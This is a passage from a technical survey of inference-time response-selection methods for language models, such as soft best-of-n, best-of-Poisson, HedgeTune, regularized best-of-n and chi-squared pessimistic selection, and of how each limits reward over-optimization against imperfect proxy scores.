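With λ = 10, soft selection still works however many candidates there are. At n = 256 it already gives about 0.81, so its protection is more than 0.7 and its capability loss is less than 0.01. But the method doesn't supply the right λ. At λ = 50 most of the gain over a single random response (0.49) is gone, and at λ = 100 the result is worse than a random response.

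The two columns are similar because λ has much the same effect as n. With percentile scores and a large pool, soft selection moves the output by about log λ − 1 nats, while plain best-of-n moves it by log n − 1 + 1/n. A deployer who generates responses only for this selection can therefore get nearly the same output from plain best-of-10 as from soft selection over 1,000 responses with λ = 10. Soft selection makes more sense when the large pool exists anyway, or when the pool size varies from prompt to prompt.

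Soft best-of-n also limits the damage from flaws that an audit misses. In the previous section's other example, the flaw affects only the top 0.01 percent of scores. With 10,000 candidates, plain best-of-n picks a response from that range 63 percent of the time. With λ = 10 and percentile scores, soft best-of-n does so about 0.1 percent of the time, however large the pool. An audit with 256 responses per prompt can therefore justify using λ = 10 with a much larger pool, although it could not justify using plain best-of-n with that pool.

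This protection depends on using percentiles. Suppose a pool has 99 responses with raw scores between 0 and 1 and one garbled response with a score of 3. At λ = 10, the garbled response is millions of times as likely as any other, so soft selection returns it almost every time. If the system first replaces each score with its rank in the pool divided by 100, the garbled response is selected only about 10 percent of the time. The drawback is that ranks ignore the size of a response's lead even when the lead is deserved.

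### When softer selection should do better

Aminian and colleagues compare soft and hard selection through upper bounds on *regret*, the shortfall in true quality against the best possible response. For an unlimited pool, their bound for soft selection is

√ε_λ · (√Ĉ + √C*) + (log C*)/λ.

C* is 1 divided by the probability that the base model assigns to the truly best responses, and Ĉ is the same quantity for the highest-scoring responses. ε_λ is an average of the score's squared error that gives more weight to large errors as λ grows. At λ = 0 it is the ordinary mean squared error, and as λ goes to infinity it becomes the largest squared error on any response.

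For plain best-of-n, the second term disappears, but the first contains that largest error. Soft selection therefore has the smaller bound if some λ reduces the error term by more than (log C*)/λ, which is most likely when the score is usually accurate but occasionally very wrong. If the score has no errors, plain best-of-n has the smaller bound because soft selection only adds the second term.

A smaller bound doesn't guarantee a smaller loss, though. Suppose the top score and the best quality are both 1, about 5 percent of responses reach each, and the rest are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The score is exact except on one response in a thousand, where it is off by 0.5. The bound is 0.60 for soft selection at λ = 10 and 4.5 for hard selection, although the loss cannot exceed 1. But hard selection loses at most 0.01, because at most 2 percent of the top scorers have a wrong score, while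 soft selection loses about 0.07, because it often returns a response from below the top group. The analysis explains why soft selection can help, but a deployer can't use it to choose between soft and hard selection.

*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) supports the general idea with a model simple enough to solve mathematically. For a fixed number of samples, an intermediate λ minimizes the error, and the best λ decreases as the score diverges from true quality.

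Aminian and colleagues also tested OLMo-2 1B, a small open language model, on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. They selected responses with a strong reward model and with a weaker one, and GPT-4o rated the results for harmlessness. With the weaker reward model, selecting from large pools made the answers worse, and soft selection reduced the decline. The evidence is limited because they defined a scale from 0 to 2 in their instructions to GPT-4o but then asked it for a 1, 2 or 3.

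### Best-of-Poisson

Soft best-of-n has two settings, n and λ. Khalaf and colleagues propose *best-of-Poisson*, which has only one, μ. For each prompt, the system draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, generates that many responses plus one, and returns the highest scorer. It generates μ + 1 responses on average.

The winner is below percentile u if the first response is below u, which has probability u, and no further response is above u, which has probability exp(−μ(1−u)). Multiplying the two and taking the slope gives the density of the winner's percentile,

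(1 + μu) · exp(−μ(1−u)).

Near the top of the ranking, the exponential changes much faster than the factor in front of it, so the density of best-of-Poisson is close to that of the tilted distribution. Khalaf and colleagues calculate that, at the same average percentile, best-of-Poisson has at most 0.007 nats more KL divergence than the optimum.

This advantage is smaller than it sounds, because with percentile scores plain best-of-n also stays within about 0.02 nats of the optimum at every n. In the example with the worthless top 1 percent, best-of-Poisson with μ = 10 uses an average of 11 responses and reaches 0.806, which is slightly below the result for plain best-of-10. Its practical benefit is that μ can take any value, while n must be a whole number. It also needs far fewer responses than soft selection from a large pool.

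### HedgeTune: finding the setting from labelled responses

Khalaf and colleagues designed the algorithm *HedgeTune* to choose n, λ or μ with an audit set. It works as follows:

1. Collect responses with both a proxy score and a trusted label of true quality.
2. Replace each proxy score with its percentile u.
3. For the chosen selection rule, express the average true quality of the selected response as a function of the setting.
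4. Calculate the marginal gain, which is the slope of this function.
5. Find the setting at which the marginal gain is zero, for example by repeatedly halving the interval in which it changes sign. For best-of-n, round the result to a whole number.

With Q(u) again for the average true quality at percentile u, the condition for best-of-n is

∫₀¹ Q(u) · (1 + n log u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

In one of the paper's toy examples, Q(u) is proportional to u¹²(1−u), which peaks at the 92nd percentile. The selected response's average quality is then proportional to n/((n+12)(n+13)). The condition gives n = 12.5, and the nearest whole numbers, 12 and 13, give the same average quality.

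For soft selection the condition has a simple interpretation. A small increase in λ moves probability from candidates below the current average score to candidates above it. If pᵢ is the probability of candidate i, qᵢ its true quality, uᵢ its score and ū the average score under these probabilities, the marginal gain is

Σᵢ pᵢ qᵢ (uᵢ − ū).

This is the covariance of true quality and score among the responses that the rule selects. While it is positive, higher-scoring selections tend to be better, and raising λ improves average quality. In the five-candidate example, the covariance falls from +0.005 at λ = 2 to zero at about λ = 2.5, where average quality peaks, and is −0.006 at λ = 20. For a whole audit set, HedgeTune averages the covariance over many pools. For best-of-Poisson, the quantity that must average zero is Q(u) · (u − 1 + u/(μu+1)).

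A zero is useful only if it marks the highest point. Khalaf and colleagues rely on their single-peak theorem from the previous section, which they also state for best-of-Poisson. The theorem allows four patterns, depending on how Q behaves at the two ends of the ranking.

| Pattern | Q among the lowest scores | Q among the highest scores | Effect of stronger selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises | Rises | Quality rises throughout |
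| Reward hacking | Rises | Falls | Quality rises, then falls |
| Reward grokking | Falls | Rises | Quality falls, then recovers |
| Immediate decline | Falls | Falls | Quality falls throughout |

A numerical example shows how the theorem fails when Q has several turns. Suppose responses are good between the 50th and 90th score percentiles and between the 99th and 99.9th, and worthless elsewhere. Best-of-n then returns a good response 41 percent of the time at n = 1, 63 percent at n = 3, 27 percent at n = 30 and 70 percent at n = 250. The proof uses a result about sign changes that requires a fixed function, but applies it to a function that changes with the setting. The four patterns are safe to assume when Q has at most one turn.

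Khalaf and colleagues acknowledge that even the original theorem doesn't cover soft best-of-n, and they report numerical instability when tuning it. A deployer can avoid root-finding by computing the average true quality on the audit set for each λ on a grid, directly from the selection probabilities and the labels. The deployer can then choose λ on one half of the prompts and check it on the other, as for a cap.

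### Results with language models

Khalaf and colleagues first tested the methods in a setting where they controlled the error. A Pythia model with about a billion parameters wrote 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post, and the researchers treated a reward model's score as true quality. The proxy score was the same, except that they reversed the ranking of summaries within the top 5, 10, 15 or 20 percent. They measured how often the selected summary beat a random one by at least 10 percent in true score.

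The 10 percent advantage of soft selection that the previous section reported for the smallest flaw is therefore in how often such clear wins occur, not in the score. The experiment covers one prompt with an artificial flaw and uses the true scores to choose λ, so it shows how much soft selection can gain when the tuning succeeds.

Their second experiment used the 44-million-parameter reward models from the previous section as proxies for a larger reward model, AlpacaRM, whose scores were treated as true quality. A 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model had answered 1,000 instructions from the public dataset AlpacaFarm. They trained the proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 preference labels from AlpacaRM, with either none or 25 percent of the labels false, and repeated each training run with four random seeds.

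Over-optimization occurred even without false labels, but it was worse with them and with less training data. In runs where true quality rose and then fell under best-of-n, soft selection with a tuned λ matched that peak and then stayed almost flat as the pool grew. In some runs the proxy was misleading from the start, and the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the score. In others, quality recovered at large n after an early decline or plateau.

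Soft selection doesn't prevent over-optimization if λ is too high. *Best-of-Tails* tested three base models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with up to 1,024 responses each. Soft best-of-n with a fixed λ typically showed the same rise and fall as plain best-of-n. In robot control, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026) found only a modest benefit, and no single λ was best for every measure and type of error.

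The test with human raters is more encouraging. *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared selection methods on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions. Best-of-Poisson with HedgeTune received an average rating of 7.79, compared with 7.56 for plain best-of-n. On the 10 percent of prompts with the worst results, the average rose from 6.73 to 7.12. In an automated test on the same questions, the average proxy score fell from 4.53 to 4.18 with Llama 3.1 8B and from 4.09 to 3.84 with Qwen2.5 7B. We would expect lower proxy scores and higher human ratings if plain best-of-n had been exploiting errors in the score. But several other cautious methods did about as well, with ratings between 7.71 and 7.84, so the result is evidence for caution in general more than for this method.

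### The labels that tuning needs

HedgeTune needs measurements of true quality to tune λ, but the deployer uses a proxy because true quality is too expensive to measure. Khalaf and colleagues call this a main limitation. They respond that tuning happens once, while the proxy has to score every response to every request. A deployer may be able to afford expert labels for a few hundred prompts but not for millions. The audit set for choosing a cap works equally well for choosing λ, and a later section uses such labels to weight several evaluators.

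Khalaf and colleagues also suggest taking the labels from a stronger judge or reward model that is too expensive for everyday use. This reduces the cost but weakens the protection. If the judge and the proxy both overrate long answers, for example, the covariance stays positive as the answers get longer, and HedgeTune returns too high a λ. At least some labels should therefore come from people or from tests that the proxy's errors can't affect.

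Percentile scores let a deployer calculate the risk of a given λ without any labels. If the score is perfect, soft selection from a large pool returns a response at the 81st percentile on average with λ = 5 and at the 90th with λ = 10. If the top-scoring 1 percent of responses are worthless, it returns one of them about 5 percent of the time with λ = 5 and 10 percent with λ = 10. The deployer can choose between these risks but can't tell which situation applies. If the evaluator ranks bad responses above good ones throughout, as some reward models did on programming tasks, any λ above zero does harm.

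*Best-of-Tails* replaces some of the tuning with a measurement on each prompt. It estimates how closely the highest scores cluster near the maximum, and uses more cautious weights when many responses score near the top. The estimate uses no quality labels, so it can't detect an evaluator that favours bad responses, and it is noisy with fewer than 50 responses. λ and other settings also still need to be validated.

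## Subtracting a penalty for unusual responses: regularized best-of-n

Caps and soft selection look only at the scores. The responses themselves also offer a clue, because a very high score is more suspect when the response is unlike anything the base model normally writes. *Regularized best-of-n* subtracts a penalty for unusualness from each score before picking the winner. It returns the candidate y with the highest value of

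r(y) − β · D(y),

where r(y) is the proxy score, D(y) measures how unusual the response is, and the weight β sets how much that matters. At β = 0 the method is plain best-of-n.

*Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method with two penalties, one based on the base model's probabilities and one on the similarity between candidates. Later sections cover penalties learned by an auxiliary network, as in *From Curiosity to Caution*, and penalties applied to each token during generation.

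### Penalizing improbable responses

Many training methods keep a model close to its starting point by penalizing KL divergence, and the first form does the same for a single response. Returning y with certainty corresponds to a distribution with all its probability on y. Its KL divergence from the base model is log(1/p(y)), where p(y) is the base model's probability of y. The rule therefore picks the candidate with the highest value of

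r(y) + β log p(y).

With a very large β, it returns the most probable candidate and ignores the score.

Despite its origin, this rule can push the output away from the base model's usual distribution, toward the most common responses. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* shows that adding a multiple of log p(y) to the score in soft selection has the same effect as lowering the base model's sampling temperature. If all scores are equal, soft selection without this term reproduces the base model's normal variety, while the rule above always picks the most likely candidate.

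Jinnai and colleagues point out two further problems. The penalties are large and vary widely. For a question about actors who started on Broadway, they ranged from 627 to 5,870 nats over 128 responses. The penalty also ignores meaning, so "Yes I will do it." and "Yes I'll do it." count as entirely different outputs.

### Penalizing responses unlike the other candidates

The second form uses the *Wasserstein distance*, which is the least average distance over which probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Here the n candidates stand in for the base model's distribution, each with a share of 1/n. To put all the probability on y, every share has to move to y, so the Wasserstein distance is simply the average distance from y to the candidates. If distance is 1 minus similarity, the rule picks the candidate with the highest value of

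r(y) + β · (1/n) Σⱼ s(y, yⱼ),

where s is the similarity of two responses. Jinnai and colleagues convert each response into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and use the cosine of the angle between two embeddings as s.

With a very large β, this rule becomes *minimum Bayes risk decoding*, an older method from speech recognition and machine translation. That method generates several outputs and returns the one most similar, on average, to the rest, without using a reward model. If similarity is 1 for identical final answers and 0 otherwise, minimum Bayes risk decoding is majority voting, as Fernandez Astudillo, Sultan and colleagues (2025) note in *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk*. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (2023) makes the same point about self-consistency, a popular technique where a model reasons through a problem several times and returns its most frequent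 answer.

### An example with four candidates

Suppose a user asks how to remove red wine from a cotton shirt. Candidate A is a short, bland reply, B gives good instructions, and C gives incomplete ones. D is a polished answer that recommends ironing the shirt dry, which sets the stain. A has a similarity of 0.8 to both B and C, and 0.4 to D. B and C have a similarity of 0.7 to each other and 0.3 to D. Each candidate has a similarity of 1 to itself.

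| Candidate | Proxy score | True quality | Average similarity | Score + similarity (β = 1) | Tokens | log p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 20 | −30 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 1.45 | 90 | −120 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 1.30 | 60 | −84 |
| D | 0.85 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 1.35 | 70 | −140 |

Plain best-of-4 returns D. The similarity rule returns B for any β between 0.5 and 5. Below 0.5, the penalty is too weak and the rule still returns D. Above 5, it returns A, which is the most typical candidate but contains little information.

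The likelihood rule returns D up to a β of about 0.0032 and A above that, but never B, because a 20-token reply has a far higher probability than a 90-token one. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* divides log p by the number of tokens to avoid this bias toward short replies. With that change, the rule returns B at every β above 0.15.

### The original experiments

Jinnai and colleagues tested the similarity rule on 805 instructions from AlpacaFarm and on 1,000 prompts each from the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of a public Anthropic dialogue dataset. The base models, Mistral 7B and Dolly 3B, generated up to 128 responses per prompt. The proxy scores came from three reward models, SHP-Large, SHP-XL and OASST. They used a more accurate reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, to approximate true quality. The proxies were weak on AlpacaFarm, where their scores had a rank correlation of only 0.32 to 0.40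 with those from Eurus.

The similarity rule had lower proxy scores than plain best-of-n but higher Eurus scores in most settings. It also did better than minimum Bayes risk decoding, so the proxy scores still helped. The likelihood rule barely improved on plain best-of-n.

The penalty helped less when the proxy was better. When SHP-Large was the proxy and the closely related SHP-XL was the standard of quality (rank correlation 0.66), the best β was close to zero and the penalty helped little or not at all. In another test, the proxy was trained on 4,000 preference labels from the standard, with no errors added, and the two rules performed equally well. As in the studies by Gao and colleagues and Khalaf and colleagues, a reward model defined true quality, and Jinnai and colleagues acknowledge that they did no human evaluation.

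### Which errors the penalties guard against

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) showed in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* that regularized selection can be seen as a way to prepare for the worst case. Let e(y) be how much the score overstates the quality of response y.

For the likelihood penalty, the theorem covers all errors e(y) for which the average of exp(e(y)/β) over the base model's responses is at most 1. Response y alone contributes p(y) · exp(e(y)/β) to that average, so its error can be at most β log(1/p(y)). The likelihood rule subtracts exactly this amount from each response's score, as if each score had the largest error allowed.

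The similarity penalty is based on the assumption that the errors of any two responses differ by at most β times the distance between them. The error of a response y then exceeds the pool's average error by at most β times y's average distance from the other candidates. Subtracting that amount from y's score gives a lower bound on y's true quality, apart from a constant that is the same for all candidates. The rule picks the response with the highest lower bound.

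Ichihara and colleagues proved these results for random versions of the two rules, which draw a response from the distribution with the best worst case. The random similarity rule amounts to picking a candidate at random, then switching to the candidate with the highest score after subtracting β times its distance from the first pick. In the example with β = 1, it returns B half the time and C and D a quarter of the time each, so it still chooses the bad answer fairly often.

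The guarantees hold only if the evaluator's errors fit the assumptions, and Ichihara and colleagues did not check whether they do. The guarantees also don't rule out harm from a larger pool of candidates. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes a different penalty and proves that, with it, adding candidates never reduces performance. Previously, only the chi-squared penalty of Huang and colleagues, explained in the next section, had this property.

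### A comparison with simpler rules

Ichihara and colleagues also compared the methods on the same three datasets, with 128 responses per prompt from Mistral 7B and five reward models as proxies. They tuned β on separate prompts and measured how often each method's response got a higher Eurus score than plain best-of-n's, counting ties as half a win. A method with a win rate above 50 percent beats best-of-n.

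They added a simple rule that subtracts β divided by the number of tokens, so shorter responses lose more points. The table shows win rates in percent. The second column averages all 15 combinations of dataset and proxy. The third covers the best proxy, RM-Mistral-7B, and the last covers the worst case, SHP-Large on the harmlessness prompts.

| Rule | All combinations | Best proxy | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
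| Similarity penalty | 51.8 | 49.9 | 62.2 |
| Length penalty | 51.3 | 50.9 | 54.8 |
| Similarity penalty, random version | 50.0 | 50.0 | 51.2 |
| Likelihood penalty | 40.7 | 48.7 | 46.9 |
| Minimum Bayes risk (no proxy) | 35.9 | 11.3 | 57.4 |
| One random response | 23.8 | 3.6 | 52.7 |
| Likelihood penalty, random version | 19.3 | 3.9 | 42.3 |

The average gain from the similarity penalty is small. With 805 to 1,000 prompts per dataset, chance can shift a single win rate by up to about 3 points. The only clear gains were on harmlessness, with win rates of 62.2 percent for SHP-Large and 57.1 percent for SHP-XL, whose rank correlations with Eurus on that task were only 0.09 and 0.14. With SHP-Large, even a random response beat plain best-of-n slightly more than half the time. An audit would have led a deployer to reject SHP-Large for this task, which would have been a better remedy than the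 penalty, even though the penalty's gain was largest there. With the best proxy, the similarity penalty neither helped nor hurt.

The length rule did nearly as well on average and never fell clearly below 50 percent. It mainly removes very short responses. At β = 20, going from 20 to 40 tokens adds 0.5 to the score, while going from 200 to 220 adds less than 0.01. A deployer should therefore try such a rule before building a more complicated one. Eurus may itself overrate length, however, so the rule's success doesn't show that longer answers are better.

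The likelihood penalty did worse than no penalty. Tuning chose the smallest available β, 0.0001, in all 15 cases, so the best value was probably even smaller or zero. Even 0.0001 has a noticeable effect, changing the difference between two scores by up to 0.5 when their penalties are as far apart as in the Broadway example. At such a small β, the random version's formula should select almost the same responses as the ordinary version, but on AlpacaFarm with the OASST proxy it won only 12.6 percent of comparisons at its tuned β, against 47.7 percent for the ordinary version. A numerical problem in the experiment may be responsible.

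### Where the penalties go wrong

In Ichihara and colleagues' data, longer responses were much less probable (correlations between −0.85 and −0.92). Probability was almost uncorrelated with the Eurus score on helpfulness and harmlessness (−0.10 and 0.09) and slightly negatively correlated with it on AlpacaFarm (−0.22). Averaging log-probability over tokens removes the advantage of short responses but still rewards predictable wording.

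Likelihood can help when all answers have the same length. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* tested the LLaVA 1.5 7B model on multiple-choice science questions with pictures, which it had to answer with a single letter. The model was right 63.4 percent of the time when it sampled its answer and 66.1 percent when it always gave its most probable letter. The researchers then paired the model with an artificial evaluator whose accuracy they could adjust.

 

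They added the model's log-probability for each letter to the evaluator's score, weighting the two separately, and tuned the weights on 200 questions. As the evaluator became less reliable, the combined score's accuracy fell to roughly that of the model alone, while following only the evaluator produced more and more wrong answers.

**Rare correct answers.** Best-of-n is most valuable on hard prompts, where perhaps one response in ten is correct. The similarity penalty falls heavily on those correct responses because they are rare. Suppose 60 percent of the candidates give the same wrong answer, 10 percent give the right one, and responses count as similar when they have the same final answer. The right answer must then score more than 0.5β higher than the wrong one to win.

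Fernandez Astudillo and colleagues reduce this problem by weighting each candidate's vote in proportion to exp(r/β), so that high-scoring candidates count for more. If two candidates with the correct answer each score 0.9 and eight with the same wrong answer each score 0.3, the correct answer wins by about five to one at β = 0.2. On competition mathematics and programming, they report that the method did at least as well as both best-of-n and minimum Bayes risk decoding. But the weighting also makes overrated responses count for more, which removes some of the protection.

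**Errors in the similarity measure.** The similarity measure is another imperfect score, and selection can exploit it too. *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues, 2026) tested different similarity measures for selecting from 256 candidate translations that a model produced from English into German. Selecting with BLEURT, a neural measure of translation quality, raised the BLEURT score by 7.4 points over the baseline but lowered BLEU, which counts matching word sequences, by 1.4. Scores on other neural measures rose by 1 to 2 points, so only part of the gain was specific to BLEURT. *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025) gives a bound on the loss. The part of the bound due to sampling shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but the part due to errors in the similarity measure stays the same however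 many candidates there are.

The number of pairwise comparisons grows roughly with the square of n, from 8,128 for 128 candidates to 523,776 for 1,024. This matters if a neural network has to read both texts in each pair. Cosine similarity avoids this growth, because scaling every embedding to length 1, averaging them, and taking the dot product of each with the average gives the same result with work that grows only in proportion to n. Even without optimized software, Jinnai and colleagues computed the similarities of 128 responses in 2 seconds, compared with 134 seconds to generate them.

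### Choosing the weight

Jinnai and colleagues tried values of β from 0.000001 to 20 on 1,000 development prompts and kept the one with the highest Eurus score at n = 128. They used the same β for smaller values of n.

| Dataset | SHP-Large | SHP-XL | OASST |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Helpfulness | 0.05 | 0.1 | 20 |
| Harmlessness | 2 | 2 | 20 |

The chosen weights differ by a factor of 400, so a deployer can't copy a value from another system. They probably differ partly because the scores use different scales, and β has to convert similarity into score points. The values chosen for OASST are the largest the researchers tried, so the best weight may be higher.

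Within one system, β needs less careful tuning. The similarity rule beat plain best-of-n over a wide range of β, and in a later analysis 10 development prompts were enough to find a nearly optimal value. Ten prompts with 128 responses each still require 1,280 quality labels, which a reward model can supply in seconds but human experts can't. As with a cap or λ, the deployer should check the chosen β on prompts not used to choose it.

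Too large a penalty weight β worsens the results when the evaluator is good. With RM-Mistral-7B as the proxy, minimum Bayes risk decoding, which the method approaches as β becomes very large, won only 6 to 15 percent of comparisons with plain best-of-n. If the audit shows that the score is reliable at the planned n, a β of zero is a sensible choice.

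## Discounting scores that cannot be trusted: pessimistic selection

*Pessimistic selection* ranks responses by a low estimate of their true quality instead of by their scores. If one response scores 0.9 but its true quality could be as low as 0.5, and another scores 0.8 but its true quality is at least 0.7, pessimistic selection chooses the second. The principle comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a fixed record of past actions and cannot try new ones to test its predictions.

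A pessimistic rule needs some estimate of how wrong the scores might be. Huang and colleagues base theirs on how strongly the selection favours a response compared with the base model. *From Curiosity to Caution* measures how unfamiliar a response looks to the reward model's internal layers. (Disagreement among several evaluators, covered in a later section, is another possible signal.)

### The chi-squared penalty

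Huang and colleagues call their method *InferenceTimePessimism*. Let p(y) be the base model's probability of response y, q(y) the probability that the selection rule returns it, and t(y) = q(y)/p(y) the factor by which selection makes it more likely. A large t(y) is risky because any error in that response's score then counts many times over. The method therefore penalizes the *chi-squared divergence*,

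χ²(q‖p) = ½ · average of (t(y) − 1)² over responses y drawn from p,

and looks for the distribution q with the highest value of

(average score under q) − β · χ²(q‖p).

To see why this is pessimistic, let ε again be the root-mean-square error of the score on the base model's own responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error under q is at most ε times the square root of the average of t². If selection returns only a tenth of the base model's responses and makes each of them ten times as likely, the average of t² is 10, so the score can overstate average quality by up to 3.2ε. A little algebra then gives

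average true quality under q ≥ (average score under q) − β · χ²(q‖p) − β/2 − ε²/(2β).

The last two terms do not depend on q, so the distribution with the best penalized score also has the highest guaranteed quality.

That distribution has a simple form:

t(y) = (r(y) − τ)/β if the score r(y) is above τ, and 0 otherwise.

The *normalizing constant* τ makes the probabilities add up to 1 and also acts as a threshold, because the rule never returns a response that scores below it. Above the threshold, t(y) increases linearly with the score. The KL penalty for favouring a response grows only with the logarithm of t(y), which leads to the exponential weights of soft best-of-n, whereas the chi-squared penalty grows in proportion to t(y), so the rule can't favour a few high scorers nearly as strongly.

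### Choosing a response

The method works as follows:

1. Draw n responses from the base model and score them.
2. Find the τ at which the average of t over these responses is 1.
3. Draw new responses one at a time. Accept a response that scores above τ with probability (r − τ)/(R − τ), where R is the highest possible score, and return the first one accepted.
4. If n new responses pass without an acceptance, return one more random response.

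In their experiments, Huang and colleagues reused the first n responses in step 3 and returned the best-of-n winner if the rule accepted none of them.

Finding τ takes little more than sorting the scores. If only the top k responses score above τ, then τ = (sum of the top k scores − nβ)/k. Suppose five responses have scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, and β is 0.2. With k = 5 the formula gives 0.4, which is above the lowest score, so that response drops out. With k = 4 it gives 0.45, so the response with a score of 0.4 drops out too. With k = 3 it gives about 0.467, which is the correct τ because exactly three responses score above it.

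The table shows the probability of returning each response.

| β | τ | Score 0.2 | Score 0.4 | Score 0.6 | Score 0.8 | Score 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 0.2 | 0.467 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| 0.05 | 0.775 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.04 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A large β keeps the output close to a random draw. When β is 0.04 or below, the rule always returns the highest-scoring candidate, as plain best-of-5 does.

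With β = 0.2, step 3 accepts responses with scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 with probabilities of 25, 62.5 and 100 percent, respectively, and needs 2.7 draws on average. For scores between 0 and 1, the procedure needs on the order of 1/β responses, ignoring a logarithmic factor. Huang and colleagues point out that the same procedure with a KL penalty can need on the order of exp(1/β). At β = 0.05, 1/β is 20, while exp(1/β) is about 485 million.

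### How the limit on t(y) contains rare errors

If scores lie between 0 and 1, t(y) never exceeds 1 + 1/β. With β = 0.05, a faulty response that the base model gives once in 10,000 draws can therefore make up at most 0.21 percent of the output, no matter how large the pool is.

The next table applies the chi-squared rule, with percentile scores and a very large pool, to the earlier example in which the top-scoring 1 percent of responses are worthless. Plain best-of-n peaked at 0.814 in that example.

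| β | Average true quality | Share of worthless responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.716 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 0.807 | 4% |
| 0.03 | 0.839 | 8% |
| 0.01 | 0.817 | 14% |
| 0.001 | 0.590 | 40% |

At its best setting, the rule does slightly better than plain best-of-n does at any n. It spreads its choices over the top quarter of the ranking, while best-of-n concentrates them near the faulty end. Any β between 0.01 and 0.1 gives a quality above 0.8. If the score had no flaw, though, the rule with β = 0.03 would reach only 0.918, compared with 0.996 for plain best-of-256.

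The chi-squared rule also handles extreme raw scores better than soft selection. In the earlier pool of 100 responses, where one garbled response scores 3, soft selection with λ = 10 returned it almost every time. With the same penalty weight (β = 0.1) and the other scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chi-squared rule returns it about 24 percent of the time. Replacing the scores with percentiles reduces that to about 4 percent, so the conversion is still worthwhile.

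### What the theory guarantees

Huang and colleagues measure regret against a comparison policy that is good but not necessarily the best possible. Their *coverage coefficient* C is the average of π(y)/p(y) over responses from that policy, where π(y) and p(y) are the probabilities of response y under the policy and the base model. If the policy samples from the base model and keeps only good responses, C is 1 divided by the base model's probability of a good response, so C is 50 when one response in fifty is good.

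The table gives the bounds for quality between 0 and 1, leaving out logarithms and, except in the last row, constants.

| Method | Regret |
|---|---|
| Plain best-of-n | At most C/n + ε√n |
| Plain best-of-n, best n | At most (Cε²)^(1/3) |
| InferenceTimePessimism, n large enough | At most ε√C + βC + ε²/β |
| InferenceTimePessimism, best β | At most ε√C |
| Any method, worst case | At least ¼ · ε√C |

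The first row is the bound from the first section, with C now defined exactly. In the pessimistic method's bound, the term βC is the loss from too much caution, and ε²/β is the loss from too little. The two terms are equal at β = ε/√C, which gives the bound in the fourth row.

The last row gives a limit that no selection method can beat, even with unlimited compute. An average error of ε may be concentrated in the small group of responses that matters. If that group has probability 1/C, the error within it can be as large as ε√C, and a method that uses only scores and the base model's probabilities cannot detect it. InferenceTimePessimism reaches this limit up to constant factors. Plain best-of-n falls short of it even with the best n, as Huang and colleagues show by constructing problems with good coverage where its regret is of order ε^(2/3). If the evaluator's error shrinks tenfold, the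 pessimistic method's bound also shrinks tenfold, but the best-of-n bound shrinks only by a factor of 4.6.

This advantage largely disappears when answers are simply right or wrong. Plain best-of-n comes close to the limit if the largest value of π(y)/p(y) is not much greater than its average. The two are equal when the comparison policy gives the base model's correct answers in their usual proportions. Huang and colleagues expect a wider gap when graders judge the quality of a proof as well as its final answer, but they have not tested this.

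They call their method *scaling-monotonic*, meaning that performance does not degrade with n, but they guarantee only that, for a fixed β, the regret bound holds at every sufficiently large n. True quality can still fall as n grows if it starts above the level that the bound guarantees. In the example with the worthless top 1 percent, the rule with β = 0.001 nearly always returns the top scorer of a pool of 10, for an average quality of about 0.81. As the pool grows, quality falls to 0.59 and stays there, whereas with plain best-of-n it would keep falling towards zero.

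The best β depends on ε and C, which a deployer does not know, so the method still needs an audit set. But the deployer can choose β for quality and then make n as large as the budget allows, whereas in plain best-of-n they have to choose n with both quality and budget in mind.

### Results on mathematics and multiple-choice questions

Huang and colleagues generated about 20,000 responses per prompt and repeatedly drew pools of 8,192 from them. The table shows results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with the reward models in order of size. The figures are percent changes relative to the base model's accuracy, with standard errors, so a change of +10 would raise an accuracy of 50 percent to 55 percent.

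| Reward model | Phi-3-Mini: best-of-n | Phi-3-Mini: pessimistic | Mistral 7B: best-of-n | Mistral 7B: pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.61 ± 1.13 | +0.87 ± 0.94 | −12.10 ± 1.96 | +4.15 ± 1.77 |
| Gemma-RM | +4.10 ± 1.08 | +5.61 ± 0.92 | +22.46 ± 2.08 | +25.41 ± 1.87 |
| Llama-RM | +12.12 ± 0.95 | +12.03 ± 0.90 | +58.31 ± 1.86 | +57.30 ± 1.77 |
| ARMO-RM | +13.12 ± 0.96 | +12.44 ± 0.88 | +63.69 ± 1.76 | +53.19 ± 1.77 |

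The first section described the Phi-3-Mini results for the weakest and largest reward models. With Mistral 7B, the differences are larger in both directions. The pessimistic method turned a 12 percent loss into a 4 percent gain with OASST, but reduced the gain with ARMO-RM by about a sixth.

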